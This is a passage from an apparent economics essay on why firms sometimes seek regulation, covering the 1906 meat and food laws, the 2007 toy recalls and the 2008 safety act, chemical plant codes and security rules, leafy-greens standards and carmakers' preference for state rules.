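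Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argued that the big packers wanted the 1906 law, calling them "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. His evidence includes their support for the 1891 law and their praise for the 1906 one. Rothbard, a libertarian economist, likewise traced the drive for inspection to the big packers and their European markets. Their argument is well supported for exports in the 1890s, but it is harder to reconcile with Lorimer's promise to block Beveridge's bill, and Armour praised the 1906 law only after it had passed.

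Newman agrees that the packers gained but thinks they were defending themselves. In his account, reformers wrote a bill that would have hurt the packers, who rewrote it until it hurt their small competitors instead. He relies on the hearings, the trade press and company letters, and his order of events fits what happened in May and June better than Kolko's does. The reformers (the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms) started the campaign without the packers (the "bootleggers") and wanted a harsher law than the packers could accept.

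His evidence that the packers profited is less convincing. The number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, but a firm that stopped selling across state lines could have kept selling within its own state. Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth in 1906 to over 9 percent in 1910, but 1906 was the year of the scandal, so profits may have been unusually low. The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter grew from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, but the world war brought huge European orders in that period, and the share had fallen to 58 percent by 1929.

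He is more persuasive about how public funding worked. The department had a fixed sum to spend, and when it judged a plant too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector", it made the plant stop trading across state lines. Roosevelt's fee would have brought in more money as the number of animals grew, so the department would have had less reason to turn small plants away. The big packers may have foreseen this, because the department had been short of inspectors before 1906, or they may only have wanted to avoid paying the fee. Either way, public funding gave them an advantage over small plants as well as saving them money.

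Several of these writers dislike regulation in general. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, and the title of the blog Cafe Hayek's *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016) makes its view of Libecap's subject plain. This bias matters when they judge whether the public lost, though it doesn't make their archival work wrong. Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat. He argues that home freezers and refrigerated trucks would have reduced the danger without it, but they came too late to help people eating meat in 1906.

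### Whiskey, patent medicines and two Senate votes

Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act on the same day. To test statistically who wanted that law, Law and Libecap compared a March 1903 Senate vote on whether to consider a similar bill with the February 1906 vote on the bill that passed. Between the votes, in autumn 1905, *Collier's* magazine published a series exposing patent medicines, many of which contained alcohol or opiates. The share of senators voting yes rose from 32 to 71 percent.

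In 1903, senators were less likely to vote for the bill if their states made a lot of patent medicine or produced blended whiskey, which the bill would have put at a disadvantage. By 1906, neither industry had a statistically significant effect on the vote, while support for the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which Law and Libecap used to measure the strength of reformers in each state, had become significant. In both years, senators from states that made straight whiskey, the blenders' more expensive competitor, were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The straight whiskey industry was therefore already seeking an advantage in 1903, but it needed public anger to get the law passed.

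The evidence is limited to two votes, one of which was only on whether to take up a bill. The temperance union also opposed alcoholic medicines, so its strength is an imperfect measure of concern about food. Still, the result suggests that a scandal can weaken the firms opposing a rule without removing the influence of firms that hope to profit from it.

The firms that gained in 1906 did not keep their advantage. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who first enforced the food law, favoured straight whiskey, but his successors did not. They helped willing firms improve their products but had little success against unwilling ones, because they had to win in court. From 1912 they had to prove that a medicine seller intended fraud, and the patent medicine trade largely escaped enforcement. Meat inspectors, by contrast, worked on the killing floor and could withhold the stamp without going to court. If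 the packers had kept their court-review clause, the inspectors might have had as much trouble as Wiley's successors did.

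## Safety that a buyer cannot see: toy makers after the 2007 recalls

In June 2007 Carter Keithley, president of the Toy Industry Association, told a Senate hearing that the industry's voluntary safety standards deserved Congress's continued support. Over the summer, companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint, and parents began to distrust any toy made in China. The association's members, who supplied about 85 percent of the toys sold in the United States, now faced customers who doubted the whole industry, as the meatpackers had. In September Keithley returned to the Senate and asked for a federal law requiring safety testing. *Enhancing the Safety of Our Toys* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2008) contains both testimonies.

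### How lead got past the tests

The United States had banned lead paint on toys about thirty years before the 2007 recalls, because lead damages children's brains and small children chew their toys. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Total Recall* (2008) pointed out that no law required anyone to test a toy before selling it. For many other hazards, the only standard was ASTM F963, which was voluntary and which the industry had helped to write. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for toys, had to rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce a danger and most firms were likely to follow it. Nancy Cowles of the campaign group Kids In Danger told senators that most parents thought toys were tested before they went on sale.

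Mattel, the world's largest toy maker, made about half its toys in its own factories and bought the rest from outside manufacturers, some of which hired subcontractors. About 65 percent of its toys came from China. Mattel told the outside manufacturers to buy paint from certified suppliers or test it themselves, and it tested samples from the first production run of every toy. Its chief executive, Robert Eckert, said that some manufacturers had hidden subcontractors from Mattel or failed to give the subcontractors certified paint.

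Jerry Storch, who ran the Toys "R" Us chain, thought the tests had been sound but too infrequent. Companies tested the first batch of a toy and then retested from time to time, and somebody had switched the paint between tests. Suppose a factory paints 50 batches a year and the company tests five. If one batch gets bad paint, the company has a one in ten chance of finding it. Testing every batch would cost ten times as much, and each lead test destroys a toy.

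In June 2007 the toy company RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys. In early August Mattel's Fisher-Price brand recalled another 1.5 million toys because of lead paint. On 14 August Mattel announced a recall of about 19 million toys worldwide, and three weeks later it recalled 800,000 more, including 675,000 Barbie accessories, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Toy Industry Backs Federal Testing Requirements*.

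Keithley argued that the standards were good but that the industry had failed to make sure factories followed them, a failure he called the "assurance gap". This explanation suited an association that had led the work on the standards. It was right about lead paint but less convincing about magnets. Kidscreen's *TIA leads Chinese safety standards push* (2007) reported that some 18.2 million of the toys in Mattel's August recall had small magnets that could come loose. If a child swallows two, they can pull together through the wall of the intestine. A 20-month-old boy had died this way in 2005 after swallowing magnets from another company's toy, but the voluntary standard did not cover the danger until May 2007.

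### Losing sales to other companies' recalls

*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) provides the best evidence of what the recalls cost careful firms. It uses monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Companies that had recalled nothing sold about 25 percent less at Christmas 2007 than in 2005, after statistical adjustments. Where a company had recalled a type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30 percent lower. But these companies' other types of toy sold better than those of companies with no recalls, perhaps because large firms could afford to advertise them or because parents didn't know which company made which brand.

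The size of these losses is uncertain because toy fashions change every year and nobody knows what would have sold without the recalls. But the published version of the study, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), also found large losses among companies with no recalls. In an October 2007 poll that the first version cites, 45 percent of American adults said they would avoid toys from China.

A toy company could try to reassure parents on its own. In October 2007 Jay Horowitz, the owner of American Classic Toy, began prominently labeling his products as free of lead-based paint. *Toy Makers Mount Drive to Salvage China's Safety Reputation* (Greenlees, 2008) describes him as part of an industry campaign to win back trust. The label had the same weakness as a meatpacker's own certificate, because any careless rival could copy it. A well-known brand was not much more help, since lead had reached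 Mattel's toys even though the company had some of the strictest rules in the industry.

Leaving China was not practical for most companies either. Philip Shoptaugh, a California toy maker, doubted that shoppers would pay twice as much for a doll made elsewhere.

### Ten weeks from opposition to support

At the June hearing, Keithley said that the CPSC had all the legal authority it needed and that no government testing system could cope with so many products. In mid-July he visited Congress and suggested an industry-run testing programme. Senators introduced a bill to require independent testing of toys for children aged five and under, and the association went back to question the need for it. Kidscreen reported that the association hoped to avoid a government-enforced system. On 28 August, two weeks after Mattel's largest recall, the association's board voted to support a federal testing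 requirement.

The dates fit an insurance motive as well as a trust motive. When the association proposed its three-part plan, the bill was already before the Senate, and the Christmas sales losses had not yet happened, though toy makers had good reason to fear them. The association also tried to keep control of the details. Besides the federal requirement, its plan called for standard industry-wide testing procedures and criteria for approving laboratories, both of which it would develop with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates voluntary standards. Keithley wanted the government to act "as a watchdog and an enforcer of conformance with private sector standards". In TDmonthly Magazine's *TIA's President Speaks on Product Safety*, he said the association supported the principles of the Senate bill but was not endorsing any particular bill.

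Toy makers had a reason to want a law rather than a programme of their own. Keithley counted 11 companies that had recalled toys for lead paint by September, only two of which belonged to his association. The association could not force the other nine to test their toys, but its members lost customers when a non-member's toy frightened parents. ANSI's *Toy Safety*, a draft of the industry programme, gives the programme's aim as improving "both the reality and the public's confidence" that toys were safe.

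Mattel wanted parity as well. By September it was testing samples from every production run, and Eckert asked Congress to require the same of the whole industry so that there would be "a level playing field". Mattel made this request soon after taking on the cost of testing, as we would expect of a firm with a parity motive. It also had a reputation to repair. Sally Greenberg of Consumers Union reminded the senators that Mattel had paid penalties of $1.1 million and $975,000 in earlier cases for reporting dangerous toys too slowly.

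Large retailers tightened their toy safety requirements before Congress acted. *Toy group approves safety plan* (Los Angeles Times, February 2008) reported that Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart would require more testing by outside laboratories from March and would set stricter limits on lead paint than the government did. Toy makers that sold through these chains would have to pay for the tests with or without a law, so they had less to lose from one and more reason to want one that bound companies selling elsewhere.

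### What Congress passed

The president signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. The main changes for toys were these:

| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in paint | 600 parts per million | 90 parts per million from August 2009 |
| Lead in the toy itself | No federal limit | 600 parts per million, then 300, later 100 |
| ASTM F963 toy standard | Voluntary | Mandatory from 2009 |
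| Testing before sale | Not required | Required, at a laboratory the CPSC recognises |
| Maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations | About $1.8 million | $15 million |

The Act requires *third-party testing*, which is testing by a laboratory that the manufacturer does not control. A company must have a recognised laboratory test each children's product and must then certify, based on the results, that the product meets the rules. The Act also required the CPSC to set rules for repeating the tests periodically and whenever the company changes the design, the manufacturing process or the source of a component such as paint. A factory that secretly switches paint won't report the change, so the periodic tests matter more for the problem that Storch described.

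Congress went further than the industry had asked. The Act limited lead throughout a toy and banned several phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. Keithley had warned in January 2008 that overly strict rules could apply a safety system fit for "a nuclear energy hazard" to "a building block". After the Act passed, when he had little to gain from complaining, he praised it in *Federal Law a Tribute to Participatory Government* (Keithley, 2008).

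### Small workshops and Mattel's laboratories

A toy maker's testing costs depend more on how many designs it sells than on how many toys. *CPSC Exempts Mattel From Toy Testing Requirement*, a law firm's blog post that relays an Associated Press report, puts the cost at hundreds to thousands of dollars per product. A $1,000 test adds one cent to the cost of each toy if a company makes 100,000 of them, and $5 if a woodworker makes 200. The woodworker has to pay for another test for the next design, even if it uses the same wood and paint.

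The CPSC responded by postponing some of the testing requirements and letting companies rely on tests of components. In *TIA International Toy Fair* (2010), a speech to toy makers, the CPSC's chairman explained that a toy maker could use a paint supplier's certificate if a recognised laboratory had tested the paint. One test could then cover every workshop that bought the paint, which the chairman hoped would help small businesses and people who made toys by hand.

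Congress amended the Act in 2011, three years after passing it, through H.R. 2715 (CPSC, *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification*). A company with annual sales of $1 million or less could now register with the CPSC and skip third-party testing under some rules for products it made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. It still had to meet the limits and get outside tests for lead paint and small parts. The relief did not reach every small firm. More than three-quarters of the Toy Industry Association's members had sales under $5 million in 2007, so a member with sales of $3 million was small by the industry's standards but too big to qualify.

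The Act had already given Mattel a concession by allowing a manufacturer to use its own laboratory for third-party tests if it can show that the laboratory is "firewalled", or protected from pressure within the company. Mattel had pushed hard for this provision, according to Claims Journal (2009), and in 2009 seven of its laboratories became the first to qualify. The CPSC approved four more in 2010, two of them Mattel's according to In Compliance Magazine, which gave Mattel nine of the first 11.

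The blog post's title is misleading, because Mattel still had to test its toys. Its laboratories may have been good, since the problem in 2007 was that nobody tested often enough. But a company with its own laboratory could avoid paying an outside one, and few small firms had a laboratory to submit for approval. Don Mays of Consumers Union told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the arrangement was "a little bit like the fox guarding the henhouse". Mattel replied that it still sent some products to outside laboratories.

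The provision also works against the goal of regaining parents' trust, because if parents no longer believe toy makers, they have little reason to believe tests run by a maker's own staff. Mattel's interest in cheap testing had therefore begun to conflict with the industry's interest in an outside guarantee. In June 2009 Mattel had agreed to pay $2.3 million for breaking the lead paint ban. Its six lead-related recalls in 2007 covered more than 2 million toys, so the penalty was about a dollar per toy.

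### Fewer recalls

The Consumer Federation of America, which had campaigned for the reform, counts 107 toy recalls in 2007 and 15 in 2017, a fall of 86 percent (the federation says 89 percent). It credits much of the fall to the mandatory toy standard and its accompanying tests.

A comparison that starts in 2007 makes the Act look more effective than it was, because companies were partly clearing up problems from earlier years. Storch had expected the rush of retesting that year to uncover more bad toys, and 78 percent of the toys recalled in 2007 were no longer actively selling. There were 152 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2006, compared with 276 in 2007 by Freedman and colleagues' first count (212 in the published version).

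Much of the improvement also came early. The CPSC's chairman told toy makers that toy recalls had fallen from 162 in 2008 to 41 in 2009, and recalls for lead from 85 to 14. The agency must have counted differently from the Federation, or over different months, because its 2008 figure is well above the Federation's for 2007. In early 2010 the CPSC was still not enforcing third-party tests against the general toy standard, so those tests can't explain the early fall. It was enforcing third-party tests for lead paint and small parts, but Wal-Mart and Toys "R" Us had begun demanding more outside tests before the Act passed. They may have done so partly because they expected a law, which makes the Act's effect even harder to isolate.

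The record on lead is more impressive. The Federation counts 109 recalls of children's products for lead in 2007 and one in 2017. The limits became much stricter over that period, so more products would have broken them if manufacturers had changed nothing. Such a large improvement is hard to explain without the Act, though retailers' demands and the fear of another scandal may also have helped.

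The industry wanted the Act to bring parents back, but it is less clear whether it did. The sales data that Freedman and colleagues studied end in December 2007, eight months before the president signed the Act.

### Parcels from overseas sellers

In 2007 most toys reached American families through an importer and a shop, and either could refuse an untested product. Now an overseas seller on an online marketplace can ship a toy directly to a customer. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) complained that the platforms often disclaim responsibility for these sellers' products.

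Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, told the industry's Toy Fair in February 2026 that Chinese goods made up a third of the consumer imports his agency oversees but more than three-quarters of the violations it finds. Those figures cover many products besides toys, and they partly reflect where inspectors choose to look. He also said the agency was withdrawing accreditation from Chinese laboratories that had issued false test reports. In a later speech, *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman as Prepared* (2026), he reported more than 88,000 takedown notices to online sellers in 2025. Importers must also file key product data electronically from July 2026, according to GAO.

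The Toy Industry Association, now called the Toy Association, has told regulators that toys must meet American rules and pass third-party tests "no matter where in the world they are produced". *Toy Fair Safety Legislative Seminar Tackles Industry Impacting Issues*, the association's account of the 2026 fair, highlights Feldman's promise of "leveling the playing field" for American companies that follow the law. The association's members can't easily stop testing, so they gain if the CPSC catches sellers who have never tested their toys.

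The association also wants compliance to cost its members less. It sent the CPSC suggestions for reducing regulatory burdens in 2017, and in June 2026 it again asked regulators to avoid unnecessary burdens, in comments on topics including the CPSC's plans to combat fraudulent recall claims (The Toy Association, 2026).

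## When voluntary codes fail: chemical plants and fresh produce

The Toy Industry Association asked for a federal law partly because it could not make non-members test their toys. Chemical companies and vegetable growers had the same problem. Each group wrote a voluntary code after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, then asked Congress to impose binding rules on the firms its code did not cover.

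### Members pay and outsiders share the benefit

Nash, who studies trade associations' environmental codes, points out that a firm can get many of an association's benefits without joining. Suppose now that customers who have lost trust in all three firms regain it gradually. Each firm sells 50 units at a margin of 4. Whenever one firm starts taking care, at a cost of 1 per unit, each of the three sells 10 more units at the same price, because buyers still can't tell them apart.

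| Firms taking care | Units each firm sells | Each careful firm earns | Each careless firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – | 200 |
| One | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Two | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| Three | 80 | 240 | – |

If two of the three firms adopt a code, they earn 210 each, slightly more than before, while the firm that stayed out earns 280. But if one member quietly stops taking care, it earns 240 and its partner's earnings drop to 180, so a promise alone is unlikely to keep both members following the code. A law that bound all three firms would raise each member's earnings from 210 to 240 and lower the outsider's from 280 to 240.

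King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that a code can also attract firms that want to hide a poor record, if the association can't keep them out. Members may adopt the code on paper and skip the work if the association can't see what they do. Careful and careless firms then look alike, which helps the careless ones. After an accident, a member can even cite the code in court as proof that it followed accepted practice.

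Some firms will join anyway. A company as large as DuPont accounts for so much of the chemical industry's reputation that it may gain from improving that reputation even if others contribute nothing. Some scholars also think a code can work without penalties, because members shame laggards in meetings, come to share values and teach one another better methods. King and Lenox tested whether this had happened in the chemical industry.

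### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In industry polls, most people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

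The code contained over 100 management practices but no targets. It required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", never expelled a company for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

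King and Lenox used a federal inventory of the toxic chemicals that factories release to study 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release each year. A plant that released more than the estimate counted as dirty for its type. They could then compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

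In 1990 the association's members tended to be dirtier than other firms making similar products. Many had presumably joined for reasons other than improving their image, since the association was over a century old. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which compared each firm only with itself over time, found no significant effect. But only firms that joined or left during the period could influence that test, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

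The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same pace, so the code may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. Lenox gave most of the credit to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had already replaced the codes he studied.

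Later research has not found better results for the early code on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to take part. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list that study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, but also cite research that found such programmes effective.

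Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and other economists cite their work as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. That would make sense, because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

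King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction in 2005, when it began requiring every participant to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

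### Why the nuclear operators' code held

American nuclear utilities faced outside pressure from the start. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and press the weaker ones to improve. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But every American operator belonged to it, so he had no non-members to compare them with.

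King and Lenox attribute the difference between INPO and Responsible Care partly to the small number of companies in INPO, and partly to regulation that limited competition between them. A utility with its own territory had little reason to fear that a careless rival would undercut it. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its private assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

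The utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Federal law required every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if the damages from a major accident at any plant exceeded that plant's insurance, and insurers considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Another serious accident might have turned the public against nuclear power. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but a careless company could expect its competitors to bear much of the damage. Their association also had no regulator to call in when a member ignored the code.

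### Guarding some plants and not others

The board of the chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, was meeting on 11 September 2001. Within two months the Council issued security guidelines, and in June 2002 it added a security code to Responsible Care. The new code was stricter than the old ones. Members had to rank their sites by risk, assess how terrorists might attack them and fix the weaknesses. Someone the local community trusted, such as a fire or police officer, then had to verify the physical improvements.

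Durbin (2005), in *Chemical Facility Security*, told a Senate committee on the Council's behalf that its members had spent over $2 billion on security since the attacks. That is about $1 million for each of their 2,040 sites. But many dangerous sites belonged to other companies. Stephenson (2005), in *Homeland Security*, reported that about 15,000 facilities had large amounts of the most hazardous chemicals. Council members ran only about 1,000 of these, according to an earlier government count. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that roughly 20 percent of high-risk sites had not taken comparable precautions.

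These sites also put the Council's members at risk. A terrorist who found one plant well guarded could attack another, and few people near a chlorine release would distinguish companies that followed Responsible Care from those that didn't. Membership did not guarantee security either. Critics told the Senate that reporters had found lapses at several members' plants.

The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, had argued that most firms' voluntary compliance with the code may ultimately depend on forcing the free-riding minority to comply. By 2005, the American Chemistry Council had reached much the same conclusion. Its president, Jack Gerard, wrote in *USA Today* that "our efforts alone are not enough" and asked Congress to give the Department of Homeland Security authority over the whole industry.

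According to ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005), the Council made the request because it wanted a level playing field and did not want to face a different security law in every state. The first reason is a parity motive, and the order of events supports it, because members had spent the money before they asked Congress to make others do the same. The second is a form of insurance, mainly against laws that other states might pass later. The state and local rules that Durbin described posed little threat to members, since New Jersey had accepted the Council's code as a best practice and Maryland had passed a law that mirrored it.

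The Council also attached conditions. It wanted the department to give members credit for what they had already done and to keep information about weaknesses at their plants secret. Durbin insisted that members were not asking for a more lenient standard than everyone else's. The Council asked for inspections and enforcement but resisted duties that went beyond what its members were already doing, as a firm that wants parity would.

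The main dispute was over "inherently safer technology", which means replacing a dangerous chemical, storing less of it or changing the process so that an attack would do less harm. EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing, Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules* reports that much of the hearing was about whether government should require it. The Council argued that process safety professionals should make such decisions and that officials should not use a security law as a "back door" to environmental regulation. Its point about expertise was reasonable, since a change that removes one hazard can create another. But a fence does not reduce the amount of chlorine stored behind it, and a company that had just paid for a fence had good reason to prefer a law that required fences rather than safer technology.

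### Federal rules, and what happened when they lapsed

In 2006 Congress ordered the department to set security standards for high-risk chemical plants, and in 2007 the department established the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Companies had to report if they held certain quantities of any of more than 300 chemicals. If the department judged a site high-risk, the owner had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, cyber security and background checks. The standards left owners some choice in how to meet them, as the Council had wanted. By 2023 they applied to about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities.

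In 2010, after the rules had taken effect, the Council still described itself as "fully supportive" of them. Its members had spent more than $8 billion on security over the previous decade, according to Chemical Online (2010). Such statements of support are weak evidence while a law is in force, but this law later ended.

CFATS's authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for its summer break. Although the expiry ended a costly duty, the Council's spokesman told Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* that CFATS was "not the type of program that you want to see expire". This is better evidence of a lasting preference than anything the Council told Congress in 2005.

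Besides parity with other firms, the companies lost a government service that had checked about 500,000 people with access to chemical plants against the terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves. The service cost the government about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar a person. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that six companies and three trade associations all called the loss of these checks their most significant security challenge since the lapse. The six companies were not a representative sample, and GAO chose some of them on the recommendation of officials who had run the programme.

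Nobody has measured how much security has declined. In HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, the responsible agency reported that it had been making about 160 inspections a month and finding gaps in more than a third of them. It estimated that hundreds of gaps had gone unnoticed in the months since the rules ended. The agency wanted its powers back, so it had reason to emphasise the danger, but Council members also had reason to worry about the same gaps at other companies' plants.

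As of September 2026 the rules had not returned, and high-risk plants decided for themselves how much security they needed. The agency still offered voluntary help, but it had cut most of its on-site assessments. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025. GAO recommended that the agency find a voluntary way for companies to have employees checked. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing privacy, legal problems and cost. It also disclosed that the old programme had found 13 people on the watchlist.

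### One field of spinach

Vegetable growers faced the problem of a shared reputation in September 2006, when fresh spinach contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* sickened about 200 Americans and killed at least three. The Food and Drug Administration advised people to stop eating fresh spinach, no matter who had grown it. Investigators later traced the outbreak to a single processor and probably to one field in California, but by then careful growers had lost their sales along with everyone else.

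California's produce companies responded in 2007 with a marketing agreement for leafy greens. Joining was voluntary, but companies handling nearly all of the state's leafy greens signed. They could buy only from growers who followed rules on matters such as water and animal contamination. State inspectors audited the farms, and a company that failed could lose its certification. The agreement therefore had the outside checks that Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

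But a California agreement could not bind growers in other states or abroad, and contaminated spinach from those growers could frighten shoppers just as badly. In January 2007 the board of the United Fresh Produce Association, a national trade group, called for mandatory federal standards that would apply equally to a crop wherever it was grown, including abroad. The request came four months after sales collapsed, as we would expect if growers mainly wanted their customers back. Like the chemical makers, they were also taking on costs that they wanted their competitors to bear too.

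The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 directed the Food and Drug Administration to write safety standards for produce. Congress exempted farms from most of these standards if they sold less than $500,000 of food a year and sold more than half of it directly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. Supporters of the exemption argued that small farms could not afford the paperwork and that their customers knew whom they were buying from.

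The large produce associations opposed the exemption, arguing that a small farm's vegetables can carry the same bacteria as a large one's. That is true, although an outbreak from a farm selling at a local market would probably reach fewer people than one from a plant that bags spinach for the whole country. An association worried about trust would want every farm covered, but so would large growers hoping compliance costs would drive out small competitors. We can't tell from the associations' opposition which concern mattered more.

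## When states write different rules: carmakers and chemical makers

In 2005 the American Chemistry Council said it wanted a federal security law partly to avoid a different law in every state. A *state patchwork*, or differing state laws on the same product within one national market, particularly worries manufacturers because one factory may supply all fifty states. Congress can end a patchwork through preemption, but only if the federal law sets a ceiling, which stops states from going further. Under *floor preemption*, stricter state laws survive, and a manufacturer may still have to make a second version of its product. Carmakers asked for a ceiling on exhaust rules in the 1960s, and chemical companies asked for one about forty years later, in both cases after some states had already acted.

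### What a company will pay for a single rule

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) tries to explain why Congress began to regulate air pollution in the 1960s, when environmental groups still had little organised strength in Washington. It points to the car and soft coal industries, which did have organised strength there. Both faced state and local rules that might be strict or inconsistent, and both came to prefer a federal law that would displace those rules or keep them mild.

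Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 100,000 of them in a state that adopts a strict exhaust standard. A car that meets the standard costs $50 more to build, and making two versions costs $10 million a year in extra engineering and inventory. Selling in that state therefore costs an extra $15 million a year. If a federal standard replaced the state's and added $12 to the cost of every car, the company would pay $12 million a year instead and be better off. Without the state law, the company would have had no reason to accept a federal standard.

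| State rules | Extra cost per year | Most costly federal standard the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One strict state | $15 million | $15 a car |
| Two such states with the same rule | $20 million | $20 a car |
| Two such states with different rules | $30 million | $30 a car |

These figures exclude any costs the company recovers from its customers. A second state adds $5 million if it copies the first state's rule and $15 million if it writes its own, so manufacturers have good reason to complain about inconsistency. But the company would benefit from a mild federal ceiling even if only one state were strict. A company a tenth of the size would find it too expensive to build a second version of its cars, so it would build every car to the strict standard, for $5 million. It may welcome that standard as a national rule, because its larger rivals would then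 have to meet it everywhere too.

Campaigners may want a federal law at the same time as companies do. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, use climate change to show how states that regulate first can lead both sides to seek federal standards. Environmentalists and state governments seek them because states acting alone face a collective action problem and want to spread the cost. Companies seek them to limit what states can do, which DeShazo and Freeman call defensive preemption. The two sides may then agree that Congress should act and fight mainly over whether the law should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who wanted the Sunday closing laws from the start, these companies would have preferred no rule.

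Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a different explanation, in which the advantage went to states. He argues that older, heavily developed states were already moving to reduce pollution, and that federal minimum standards for air imposed costs on the less developed states that competed with them. This explanation makes sense for factories, which can move to a state with weaker rules, but is less helpful for cars, since a state doesn't gain factories by letting its residents drive dirtier cars.

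### The belief that safety does not sell

Carmakers had long assumed that a company could not profit from safety. Their main evidence was the 1956 Ford, which the company advertised for safety features it called Lifeguard Design. In *A Moment in Time*, a short federal history, Weingroff (2021) writes that the model did not sell and that the industry then dropped safety from its advertising. A decade later, Time's *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer* quoted Lee Iacocca, a Ford vice-president, as saying, "Styling sells cars and safety does not."

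Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry in November 1965, thought carmakers had drawn the wrong lesson from Ford's 1956 safety campaign. Ford had sold fewer cars than Chevrolet in other years too, and its 1956 model looked much like the previous one. Robert McNamara, then a Ford executive, published figures in early 1957 showing that the safety options had sold well. According to Nader, Ford ended the campaign because executives who shared General Motors' (GM's) fear of unsettling buyers won an internal argument. McNamara's figures are better evidence of demand for safety than Ford's total sales, which also depended on looks and price, but they don't show how many people the advertisements put off.

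Ford could end the campaign simply by changing its advertisements, so it had no parity motive for wanting a rule.

GM treated safety as something for customers to choose. Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, a page of industry statements compiled by the industry's critics, quotes GM's Frederic Donner telling senators that features such as seat belts had to be optional until "a very high proportion of the customers" selected them, unless there were compelling reasons to fit them to every car. But Roy Abernethy, president of the much smaller American Motors, wanted the industry to do more "force-feeding" of safety features to consumers, Time reported. One small company could hardly do that alone, because a customer who resented paying for a padded dashboard could buy a Chevrolet from GM instead.

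### Carmakers prefer the states

The first safety standards Congress considered applied only to the government's own cars. The manufacturers' association objected that recognised standards already existed, meaning those written by engineering bodies with close ties to the industry. The House passed the bill in 1959 and 1962, but it did not become law until 1964. The association then persuaded the agency that bought the cars to soften its list of requirements. Nader complained that the final version mostly approved safety devices that manufacturers already sold as options.

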